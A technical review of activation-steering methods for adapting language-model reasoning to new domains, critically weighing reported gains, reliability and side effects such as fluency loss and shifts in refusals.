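Dong and colleagues' own method, AdaRAS, needs answers to the source questions but no worked solutions. The model attempts each question several times, and the known answer sorts the attempts into correct and incorrect ones. A "neuron" here is one unit inside a layer's feed-forward part. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the score is the difference between its average activation in correct and incorrect attempts at the same question:

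$$S(l,i) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mu(a_i^l, p_k^+) - \mu(a_i^l, p_k^-)\big]$$

Here $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ are the correct and incorrect attempts in pair $k$, and $\mu$ averages the activation $a_i^l$ over all tokens of an attempt. AdaRAS keeps only neurons whose average activation is positive in one group and negative in the other, then selects those with the largest scores. Selecting about 50 neurons, or 0.03% of the total, worked best. While the model writes, AdaRAS pushes these neurons towards their values in correct attempts, but only if a separate classifier predicts from the question that the model will fail.

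On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B with steering improved from 11 to 14 correct answers out of 23 (47.83% to 60.87%) on the 2024 set and from 9 to 12 out of 22 (40.91% to 54.55%) on the 2025 set. These totals exclude problems used to find the neurons. A gain of three problems is weak evidence, because even if steering turned no correct answers into wrong ones, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

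The transfer results are more convincing. Steering with neurons found on AIME improved accuracy on all seven of the other benchmarks that Dong and colleagues list, three in mathematics and four in programming. The gains over the unsteered model ranged from 1.1 points on GSM8K to 5.5 on AMC-12. Two of the programming benchmarks reuse the problems of the other two with stricter tests. Without those two, the scores imply 52 more correct answers on about 2,440 questions, a gain of 2.1 points. If steering changes the outcome on 10% of questions, the standard error is 0.64 points, so the gain is probably real.

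The gain is still small, and all the tasks are technical. The AIME neurons did about as well as neurons found on each benchmark, or slightly better, which is consistent with steering having a general effect on how carefully the model works. Steering random neurons lowered accuracy on both AIME sets by three problems, so the choice of neurons seems to matter. In a domain without answers, the failure classifier would also have to transfer. Without the classifier, AdaRAS solved one problem fewer on the 2024 set and two fewer on the 2025 set.

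### New mixtures of old vectors

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, start from steering vectors that already exist and look for a mixture that suits the new task:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i$$

For reasoning tasks, the vectors $v_i$ represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. Only the five weights $\alpha_i$ must be found for the target domain, so a handful of labelled target examples is enough. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. The objective rewards a higher probability of the right answer on examples the model first got wrong, and heavily penalises turning a right answer into a wrong one.

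The average improvement of 8.2% over nine tasks and three models appears to be relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the average gain is 4.6 overall and 2.9 on the five reasoning tasks. A large part of the reasoning gain comes from Llama-3.1-8B's programming score, which rose from 59.1% to 72.3%. On first-order logic, the task closest to CoDA's targets, the gains were 4.7 points for Llama, 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.0 for Mistral-7B.

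These tasks may not involve written reasoning. With two examples in its prompt, Mistral scores exactly 49.69% on four of the five tasks, including programming. This would make sense if each task offered two options and the model always picked the same one. In that case, the experiment would show that steering improves a choice between options, which is easier than improving a long solution.

### Syllogisms from English to Telugu

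Language models often reject logically valid arguments because their conclusions are absurd, such as "all things that have fins live in the desert, dolphins have fins, therefore dolphins live in the desert." In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) used labelled English syllogisms to correct this bias and then tested the correction in nine other languages.

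Their most successful method first trains a linear classifier, or probe, to read from the model's hidden state whether a syllogism is valid. It also computes an average state, or centroid, for each of the two classes. For a new syllogism, the probe picks a class $c$ and the method moves the hidden state $a$ towards that class's centroid $C_c$:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,(C_c - a)$$

The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of the probe alone.

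| Model (% correct) | English: unsteered | English: steered | English: probe | Other languages: unsteered | Other languages: steered | Other languages: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.1 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 60.1 | 71.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 57.6 | 77.0 | 82.7 |

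Maraia and colleagues use a strength of $\alpha = 1$, at which the formula reduces to $a' = C_c$. Taken literally, the method replaces the model's state with a constant that represents "valid" or "invalid". The probe then determines the answer and the model only outputs it, which explains why steering never beats the probe. The probe, a linear classifier, is what carries over from English to the other languages. This is interesting in itself but doesn't show that the model reasons better.

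The averages also hide some failures. In Telugu, steering lowered Mistral's accuracy from 58.6% to 49.6%, and in Bengali from 61.5% to 57.2%.

The abstract mentions partial transfer to other logical tasks, but the only new logic questions in the reported experiments are paraphrased syllogisms. Paraphrasing lowered Qwen's steered accuracy from 97.3% to 88.7%, still well above the unsteered 68.1%. The data contain only 24 logical forms, which paraphrasing and translation don't change. A probe that learned to recognise those 24 forms could score well on all these tests without capturing anything about logic in general.

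The study also tested small networks, closer to CoDA's adapter, that learn to turn the state for an ordinary syllogism into the state for its abstract version, such as "all X are Y". In the nine other languages, one such feed-forward network did about as well as the centroids on Qwen, worse on Gemma (76.5%) and slightly worse on Mistral (69.4%). On Llama it scored 51.2%, which is close to guessing and below the unsteered model.

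Maraia and colleagues conclude that, in Mistral, the networks overfit to English. Their evidence is that accuracy on the questions the probe classified correctly fell to 48.1% outside English. But with that figure, Mistral's overall accuracy could be at most 58.2%, even if it had answered every other question correctly, and the reported overall accuracy is 69.4%. The networks' failure on Llama is clearer, but it also occurred in English, so a change of language can't be the cause.

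Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the probe and trained one network per steered layer, called an Abstractor, to handle both valid and invalid syllogisms. Training pulls the network's output towards the state for an abstract syllogism of the same validity and pushes it away from the state for one of the opposite validity. They scored models by multiplying accuracy by one minus bias, where bias is the accuracy gap between syllogisms whose logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. With Abstractors trained only on English, the average score over six models rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six languages with plentiful training text, such as French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

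These are big gains from an adapter that depends on the input, but besides removing the content, the networks have probably also learned from the validity labels which of the 24 forms are valid. Removing the content perfectly should only raise accuracy to the unsteered model's score on abstract syllogisms. In English, every steered model beat that score on ordinary syllogisms, by 4% to 17% in relative terms. On a broad multilingual exam, the networks lowered scores on reasoning subjects such as formal logic, though less than on factual subjects.

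### What each method has to know

The table compares the methods by the labels they need and the largest shift they faced.

| Method | Labels from the source | Labels from the target | Shift | Gain over the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDA | Answers and worked solutions | None in training | Arithmetic, commonsense or logic to another logic dataset | 4.0 to 8.1 points on average, depending on the model |
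| Test-Time Steering Vectors | None | None | MATH500 to AMC23 | 20.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| AdaRAS | Answers | None for choosing neurons | AIME to other mathematics and programming | 1.1 to 5.5 points |
| Steer2Adapt | Contrasting texts for each trait | A handful of answers | Personality traits to reasoning tasks | 2.9 points on average |
| Centroid steering | Validity of English syllogisms | None | English to nine other languages | 11.5 to 19.4 points |
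| Abstractors | Validity of English syllogisms, each paired with an abstract version | None | English to nine other languages | 37.8 and 16.4 points on the bias-adjusted score |

The largest gains without target labels come from shifts that leave the task unchanged. Mathematics problems from a different competition still require the same kind of answer, as do syllogisms in a different language, such as Russian. CoDA attempts a larger shift and reports smaller gains. AdaRAS attempts a shift of similar size, from mathematics to programming, and gains even less. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning have also transferred between datasets, but again within mathematics.

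As with CoDA, target labels can also affect the results through the choice of settings. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths, which may be higher than a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. Kang and colleagues compared different numbers of prepended vectors by their accuracy on MATH500. Dong and colleagues found that the best strength was 0.3 on one AIME set and 0.4 on the other. The Abstractor experiments used a better method, taking the strength from English validation data and keeping it the same for every other language.

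### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve the average result while doing harm on many questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of this. It covered 40 datasets, most of which contain questions for a chat model about its personality or its attitudes as an AI system. Each question has two options, one of which expresses the target trait. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's states at the two option tokens.

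For every question, Tan and colleagues added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much higher the model scored the target option than the other. The question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven results. A positive slope means the vector moved the model toward the target option. If two questions have slopes of 3 and −1, their average of 1 suggests that the vector works, even though it moved the model away from the target option on the second question.

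In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A good part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the target option was labelled A or B, or said "Yes" or "No", but much of it remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues had balanced these details in the data used to compute the vectors, so balancing alone doesn't solve the problem.

They then tested whether vectors still worked after a change in the prompt, such as an instruction to show less of the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt tended to remain so, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. These correlations measure only how the datasets rank, and would be just as high if every effect had shrunk by half. On average, steering worked less well after the change, especially in Qwen. The shift was also small compared with those in CoDA,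 because the questions stayed the same.

Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was weak in Llama (−0.26) and moderate in Qwen (−0.46). This is a drawback for domain adaptation, where steering is most useful if the model behaves differently, and worse, in the target domain.

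Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model. The two models' results had a rank correlation of 0.77, despite their different sizes and training. If the same is true of reasoning tasks, switching to another model won't make a hard-to-steer target domain easier to steer.

### Predicting reliability from geometry

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for an explanation in the hidden states. Braun used 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, computing each vector from 250 pairs of states and testing it on 500 questions. Steering moved about a third of the questions in the wrong direction, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

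One of the two predictors is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. If all differences have length $\ell$ and the steering vector $s$ is their average, then

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\ell}$$

Braun reports that the differences are about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. By this formula, the average cosine is around 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least. So even where steering works well, a typical difference is about 60 degrees away from the vector meant to represent it.

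The other predictor is how well the two groups of states separate along the steering vector. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ as their positions on that line,

$$d' = \frac{\lvert \text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

Suppose two groups of states have bell-shaped distributions with means of −1 and 1. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and only about 2% of states fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 1 and the share rises to about 31%. With that much spread, a push of fixed length leaves some states short of the other group and carries others far past it.

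Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions that moved in the wrong direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across several model families. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models between the steering effect and a measure of how accessible a concept is to a linear readout. These studies concern traits and concepts, so it's an open question whether their predictors work for multi-step reasoning.

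Braun argues that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of training prompt, and none clearly outperformed the rest. More training data wouldn't help much, since most vectors changed little after 150 pairs.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a single direction is too simple, because it can come from harmless variation that averages out as well as from real disagreement about the right direction. Suppose each difference contains a useful component of 1 and an irrelevant component of 3 or −3, depending on whether the target option is A or B. The differences are then (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their average is (1, 0), which is the useful direction. Yet the average cosine between the differences and that direction is only 0.32. Braun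 acknowledges that the findings are correlational.

### Which causes an adapter can remove

An adapter can handle questions that need different steering directions, as long as the hidden state shows which direction each one needs. If arithmetic problems need one correction and ordering puzzles another, the two will be easy to tell apart from the model's hidden state. Simpler methods can also adapt the direction to the input. *IDEEA* (2026) groups hidden states into clusters, derives a direction for each cluster and picks one for each input. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) computes an input-dependent correction from similarities between states, without any training, and includes the fixed difference vector as a special case. An adapter can also vary the size of the correction, which would help with overshooting.

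According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, no steering method works on a concept that the hidden states don't yet represent. For reasoning, this means an adapter can't supply a verdict that depends on steps the model hasn't taken.

An adapter could either reduce or increase the effect of irrelevant details. A fixed vector has the same direction for every question, so the bias towards option A or B must come from how the later layers respond to it. An adapter could learn to compensate for this bias, but training could also teach it to use irrelevant details, because using anything in the state that predicts the teacher state lowers the loss. For example, if most FOLIO solutions that begin with a certain phrase conclude "true", the adapter may learn to push questions with that phrasing towards "true".

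An adapter's flexibility is also a risk on new inputs, because the adapter's output on states unlike its training data could be almost anything. Braun describes a trade-off between functions too simple to represent the change and functions so expressive that they overfit. One of the syllogism network designs transferred well across languages, while another did worse on Llama than no steering. An adapter therefore removes some causes of failure and makes others more likely, and only tests on the target domain can show which effect is larger.

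### Checks that need no answers

The easiest check is to count how many final answers the adapter changes. If it changes 6% of them, accuracy can't have risen or fallen by more than 6 points. If it changes many more, accuracy could rise or fall a lot, depending on whether the changes are improvements.

Logic questions also allow tests of consistency. Reordering the premises or renaming the people in a puzzle shouldn't change the answer. If a model answers two equivalent versions differently, at least one answer is wrong. So if 20% of such pairs disagree, the average error rate over both versions is at least 10%. Comparing the disagreement rate with and without the adapter would reveal some kinds of damage. A model that always answered "true" would pass, so one should also check how often the model gives each answer.

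One could train two adapters on separate halves of the source data and compare the corrections they add to the same hidden state. If the corrections are similar on held-out source questions but not on target questions, those on the target are largely arbitrary. It would also help to measure how much individual corrections vary around their average. If they vary little, the adapter behaves like a fixed vector, and the results on reversed effects apply to it directly.

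A more specific test would use the model's own solutions, which worked about as well as the dataset's when Wu and colleagues extracted CoT Vectors from GSM8K. The model could write a solution to each question in the target domain, and its state while reading that solution would replace the missing teacher state. If the adapter's corrections point towards these states more than a fixed vector does, the adapter has learned something that applies to the new domain. This test is least reliable in domains where the model makes many mistakes, because the states are only as good as the solutions.

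Another option is to predict whether steering will succeed on each question. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a way to predict from hidden states whether a steering attempt will work, before the model finishes its answer. But steering for reasoning works only if the model's answer is correct, so the predictor would have to learn from labelled source questions and then, like the adapter, transfer to the unlabelled domain.

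None of these checks would catch an adapter that makes the model consistently wrong in a plausible way. Ruling that out requires some labels, but far fewer than a full test set. Questions with the same final answer before and after steering don't affect the difference in accuracy, so an expert needs to judge only those where the answer changed. If the adapter changes 6% of the answers on 600 questions, the expert can judge those 36 questions to find the exact gain or loss on that set.

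## Side effects on accuracy, fluency and safety

Judging every changed answer in the target domain shows only how an adapter affects those questions. A model that reasons about legal cases may also have to summarise documents, follow formatting instructions and refuse some requests. Yan and colleagues report no measurement of CoDA's effect on fluency, retained abilities or safety. The evidence on side effects comes mostly from methods that steer a concept or a trait.

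### How a correction spreads

Researchers often treat a feature, such as a topic or a tone, as a direction in the hidden state. If a model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions, those directions can't all be perpendicular, so moving the state along one also moves it slightly along others. For example, a correction of length 10 whose cosine similarity with another feature's direction is 0.1 changes that feature by 1.

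Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a measure. If steering changes a state by $\Delta$ and $f$ is the direction of a feature that should stay the same, the average squared change over all such features is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top\Delta)^2\big] = \Delta^\top \Sigma\,\Delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$$

Because nobody has a full list of a model's features, $\Sigma$ is estimated from hidden states on reference text. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as the $\Sigma$-based measure of change rose, with correlations below −0.9. But the data points come from two methods at various strengths, and stronger steering increases almost any measure of change, including plain distance. These correlations therefore don't show that $\Sigma$ identifies the harmful directions.

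A large correction can also produce states unlike any the model encountered in training. Each layer in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models rescales a state to a roughly standard size before processing it, so adding a large correction shrinks the original content. For a state of length 10, adding a perpendicular correction of length 10 reduces the original content to 71% of its usual size after rescaling, and a correction of length 30 reduces it to 32%.

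These two explanations differ on which directions are dangerous. Suppose states typically have size 10 along one direction and size 1 along another. A move of 1 along the first direction counts 100 times as much in Nguyen and colleagues' measure as the same move along the second, because $\Sigma$ contains squared sizes. But that move is only a tenth of the usual size along the first direction, and equal to the usual size along the second. A method that avoids disturbing heavily used features may therefore push states further outside their normal range.

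Small effects can also add up over a long answer. In He and colleagues' experiment, direct answers averaged 17 tokens and step-by-step answers averaged 234. If steering added a 1% chance per token of an error that ruins the answer, it would ruin 16% of 17-token answers and 90% of 234-token answers. The model may recover from some errors, but its mistakes also become input for the tokens that follow. Wu and colleagues add their CoT Vector at every step of generation and don't report how the harm depends on answer length.

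### Collapse at high strength

Steering can fail abruptly, as it did when Wu and colleagues added a separate extracted CoT Vector to each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table lists accuracy on GSM8K and a rough estimate of the total shift accumulated by the top layer, relative to the shift that reading a solution causes there.

| Strength in every layer | Accuracy (%) | Estimated push relative to a real solution |
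|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 74.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 76.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 76.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 67.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 15.2 | 14.5 |

The estimate assumes that reading a solution shifts the stream by the same amount $u$ in each layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the vector from layer $l$ is then $l\,u$ and already includes the shifts from all the layers below. Adding all 28 vectors gives

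$$(1 + 2 + \dots + 28)\,u = 406\,u$$

whereas a real solution produces a difference of $28\,u$ at the top. At full strength, the steering is therefore 14.5 times too large. Real layers don't contribute equally, and they also react to the vectors added below them, but the double counting explains why a strength that is harmless in one layer is disastrous in all of them. Even the best all-layer result, 76.7%, is below the 78.2% from the best single layer.

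Adding vectors to two badly chosen layers, 8 and 14, lowered accuracy by 29.5 points, to 45.1%. The vector in layer 14 alone lowered it by 8.3 points, so the one in layer 8 would have to lower it by about 21 points alone for the two losses to add up. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between the layers. Combining layers that each help changed accuracy much less, raising it from 77.6% with layer 15 alone to 79.3% with layers 7 and 15, and to 80.1% with layer 3 as well. Wu and colleagues chose these layers using the test questions, so part of the improvement may be luck.

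Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) found a similar pattern in models without instruction tuning. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, they varied the strength of a fixed vector meant to bring out step-by-step reasoning. As the strength rose to about 2, accuracy improved but language quality declined. At higher strengths, accuracy fell below the unsteered model's and the text deteriorated badly.

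### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

The broadest comparison of side effects is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026). It introduces SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, and uses it to test 23 methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt.

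Each method must make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The test uses 500 concepts, but only 20 for full fine-tuning because of its cost. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven metrics measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, bias and refusals. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the metric's range and average the eleven, so a result of 0.10 means that the metrics fell by an average of 10% of their range. Three other metrics measure how well the effect holds in other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

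The better of the two prompts uses a separate instruction for each concept, written by a language model. Some activation methods expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt, but all of those methods also caused greater average side effects. A-PSR, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

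This result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both counts. When the weightings concentrated on a few metrics, this held in 88.6% of cases for the smaller model and 92.1% for the larger.

Methods that train the intervention generally did better than those that compute it directly from activations. The table shows some results for the smaller model, each at the strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. The first number in each cell is for English and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

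| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |
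| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Steering with the difference of means, which needs no training, reduces fluency in English nearly as much as it raises the concept score. LoReFT raises the concept score almost four times as much and hardly reduces fluency.

HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a vector from a description of the concept and the model's activations. Its effect on the concept was as strong in other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance doubled and the loss of fluency nearly tripled. This was the usual pattern. Of the 13 methods with a clear overall benefit in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. In the larger model, the counts were 14 and 10 out of 15. FLAS, the multi-step network from Jin and colleagues, is an exception because its intended effect fell by more than half outside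 English in the smaller model. In the larger model, the effect mostly held, at 1.01 compared with 1.15 in English.

The learned methods also tended to need more data. With few training examples, A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA lost more of their effect than HyperSteer and the difference of means, which kept much of theirs. The choice of examples also affected the results. When Yang and colleagues trained A-PSR in the smaller model on different sets of 24 examples per concept, its gain on a combined score of concept, relevance and fluency averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between sets.

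Weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, some gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction. This fits the idea of shared directions better than the idea that any small disturbance helps.

### From concepts to reasoning

SteerScope steers models toward concepts rather than reasoning, and some of its findings depend on that difference. Its training responses had to include the concept even if the result wasn't fully coherent, so they teach the model to go off topic. Much of the loss in relevance therefore comes from the task itself. Training a reasoning adapter doesn't create this conflict, because a sound solution also stays on topic.

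The comparison with prompting doesn't carry over directly either, because an instruction to mention a concept specifies exactly what to do, whereas an instruction to reason well doesn't supply a method. Side effects should still increase with steering strength, as they do with CoT Vectors on GSM8K. Trained methods may also keep their advantage over differences of means, though Wu and colleagues found only a small advantage outside GSM8K.

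SteerScope could also miss damage to long reasoning. Its mathematics test uses only the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, and it scores several of the other benchmarks from the probabilities of the answer options, without written steps. The results for the larger model are the better guide to CoDA because of where Yang and colleagues applied their single-layer methods. They steered layer 20 in both models, which is three quarters of the way up the smaller model but about halfway up the larger one, like CoDA's adapter.

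Yang and colleagues also cite *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) for trade-offs between a model's capabilities and the desired behaviour when researchers steer individual features.

### Changes in social behaviour and judgment

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrated on behaviour. They applied five methods based on fixed directions to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each intervention targeted one behaviour, such as making up facts, and they measured how scores changed on other datasets, from a collection of 18. If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ the score after steering, their measure of side effects over $n$ datasets is

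$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

If scores rise by 10 points on one dataset and fall by 10 on another, the average change is zero, but this measure gives 10. It also counts improvements as side effects, and sampling error alone keeps it above zero.

The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as agreeing too readily with the user, and on moral and political judgments. They exceeded 10% in Llama and were about 5% in the other two models. Steering to reduce made-up facts moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Steering can also weaken refusals and change how biased a model's answers are, even when it targets a different behaviour.

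Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, which is encouraging for steering tone or style. CoDA, however, steers reasoning and may disturb everything else. Most of the reasoning questions were also multiple choice, so they are a weak test of damage to long written solutions.

A filter may also partly explain the low figure. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. CoDA could use the same filter when choosing its layer and strength, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

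Another option is conditional steering, which intervenes only if the prompt's hidden state resembles those of prompts that need it. For most targets, it worked about as well as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for reducing bias, because those prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions and the intervention ran when it shouldn't have. A CoDA adapter for a specialised field might be easier to switch on and off correctly, since questions from different domains often have easily distinguished hidden states.

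### Adapters that switch off outside their domain

The switch can also be part of the adapter. Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025), in *Neutral Residues*, developed such a method for teaching a model a new language without damaging its English. They add a network beside the feed-forward part of each layer, and a gate multiplies its output by a number that can fall to zero. For text that resembles the model's original training data, they add a penalty on the size of the output $A(h)$ to the usual language-modelling loss:

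$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \frac{\beta}{d}\lVert A(h)\rVert_1$$

Here $d$ is the width of the hidden state, $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the output. The adapter learns to add almost nothing to English text but can still change text in the new language. English Wikipedia stood in for the unknown original training data and made up 10% of the training text.

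The table shows changes in average benchmark scores for Gemma-2B, averaged over separate runs for French, Danish, Hungarian and Slovak.

| Method | Change in English (points) | Change in the new language (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −5.9 | +4.9 |
| LoRA | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| Ordinary adapters | −2.3 | +3.4 |
| Neutral Residues | −0.9 | +4.4 |

Neutral Residues achieves about 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning with about a seventh of the loss in English performance, but it adds 20% more weights and requires training on roughly 26 billion tokens per language.

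The gate seems to matter more than the penalty. In a smaller English model learning French, the average English score was 45.3% with only the penalty, 46.4% with only the gate, and 47.1% with both. A penalty ten times as large gave 46.1%, which is lower than the score without a penalty, so the 0.7 points gained by adding the penalty to the gate may be noise. Signe Talla and colleagues also start the adapter's weights much smaller than usual, which mainly helped the model learn French.

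CoDA could adopt the idea with little extra work because it already trains on mixed batches. Each batch could include ordinary conversations and factual questions, with a penalty on any correction the adapter makes to them. This would protect other tasks but wouldn't reduce side effects within the target domain, where the adapter has to stay on. If the ordinary text contained reasoning problems similar to those in the target domain, the penalty would also suppress useful corrections.

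### A less disruptive path to the same direction

Nguyen and colleagues propose COAST for cases where steering has to stay on. It looks for the least damaging way to achieve a given effect. The method fixes how closely the steered state must point in the target direction and keeps the state's length unchanged. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a huge number of states meet both conditions, and COAST searches among them for the one with the smallest $\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta$. For example, if a feature used in arithmetic overlaps with the target direction, COAST can add movement in another direction that cancels part of the unwanted change.

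Nguyen and colleagues used COAST to change whether four models refuse certain requests, and measured the models' accuracy on six small benchmarks. At the same rate of steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. But a simple rotation towards the target direction, which also preserves the activation vector's length, did almost as well.

| Model | COAST minus rotation: steering success (points) | COAST minus rotation: accuracy (points) |
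|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Most of the improvement over vector addition therefore comes from keeping the state's length fixed, not from the weighting by $\Sigma$. On GSM8K, COAST beat rotation in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. This could be a real benefit for written reasoning, but the test had only 100 GSM8K questions, and averaging over many steering strengths doesn't make up for such a small sample. COAST slows generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with no steering.

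CoDA can't use COAST unmodified because CoDA's adapter has no fixed target direction. It could rescale each corrected state to the length it had before correction, which takes almost no extra compute. A more thorough version would add $\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta$ to the training loss. But the teacher state may differ from the question state in exactly the directions where this penalty discourages changes, so the penalty might also reduce accuracy.

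### Staying close to the original state

Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea directly to reasoning. They train a small classifier $f$ to distinguish hidden states in step-by-step answers from those in direct answers. While the base model writes, their method looks for a new state $h$ that the classifier associates with step-by-step reasoning but that stays near the original state $h_0$:

$$\max_h\;\log f(h) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

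The method changes a state only if the classifier considers it less than 50% likely to belong to a step-by-step answer, which limits the number of changes. The search stops once the classifier is 90% confident, which limits their size.

On GSM8K, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 11.3% to 17.2% and Gemma-7B's from 21.6% to 28.8%. The best fixed vectors reached 15.9% and 26.8%, respectively. The main comparison gives every fixed vector a strength of 1, which isn't necessarily its best setting, but in a separate test over many strengths, the best fixed vector still did worse than the method.

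It is less clear whether steering can elicit reasoning without harming language. When Wang and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for Mistral from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, but fluency fell from 5.56 to 5.27 and perplexity worsened from 5.32 to 5.59. The 18.2% is a percentage point above their main result for the same settings, so small differences in accuracy mean little here.

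The fluency score measures how varied the short word sequences in a text are. It falls when a model gets stuck in a loop, but a sound calculation that repeats the same terms also scores lower, so a moderate drop is not clear evidence of worse language. It is harder to explain why language quality fell as $\lambda$ rose but stayed above the unsteered model's throughout, since raising $\lambda$ should keep the text closer to the unsteered model's. The score may partly reflect answer length, because a short direct answer leaves little room for variety.

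The method also needs a lot of computation. It takes up to 200 optimisation steps for each state it changes, and it works on half the layers. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, that is up to 3,200 small steps per token. CoDA's adapter needs only one pass through a small network, so penalising distance during training would be a more practical way to get the same protection.

### Tests for CoDA

The easiest first test is to run the model with and without the adapter on a few thousand everyday instructions and measure how much its next-token predictions change. This needs no reference answers, and it would show whether the adapter stays nearly inactive outside reasoning tasks.

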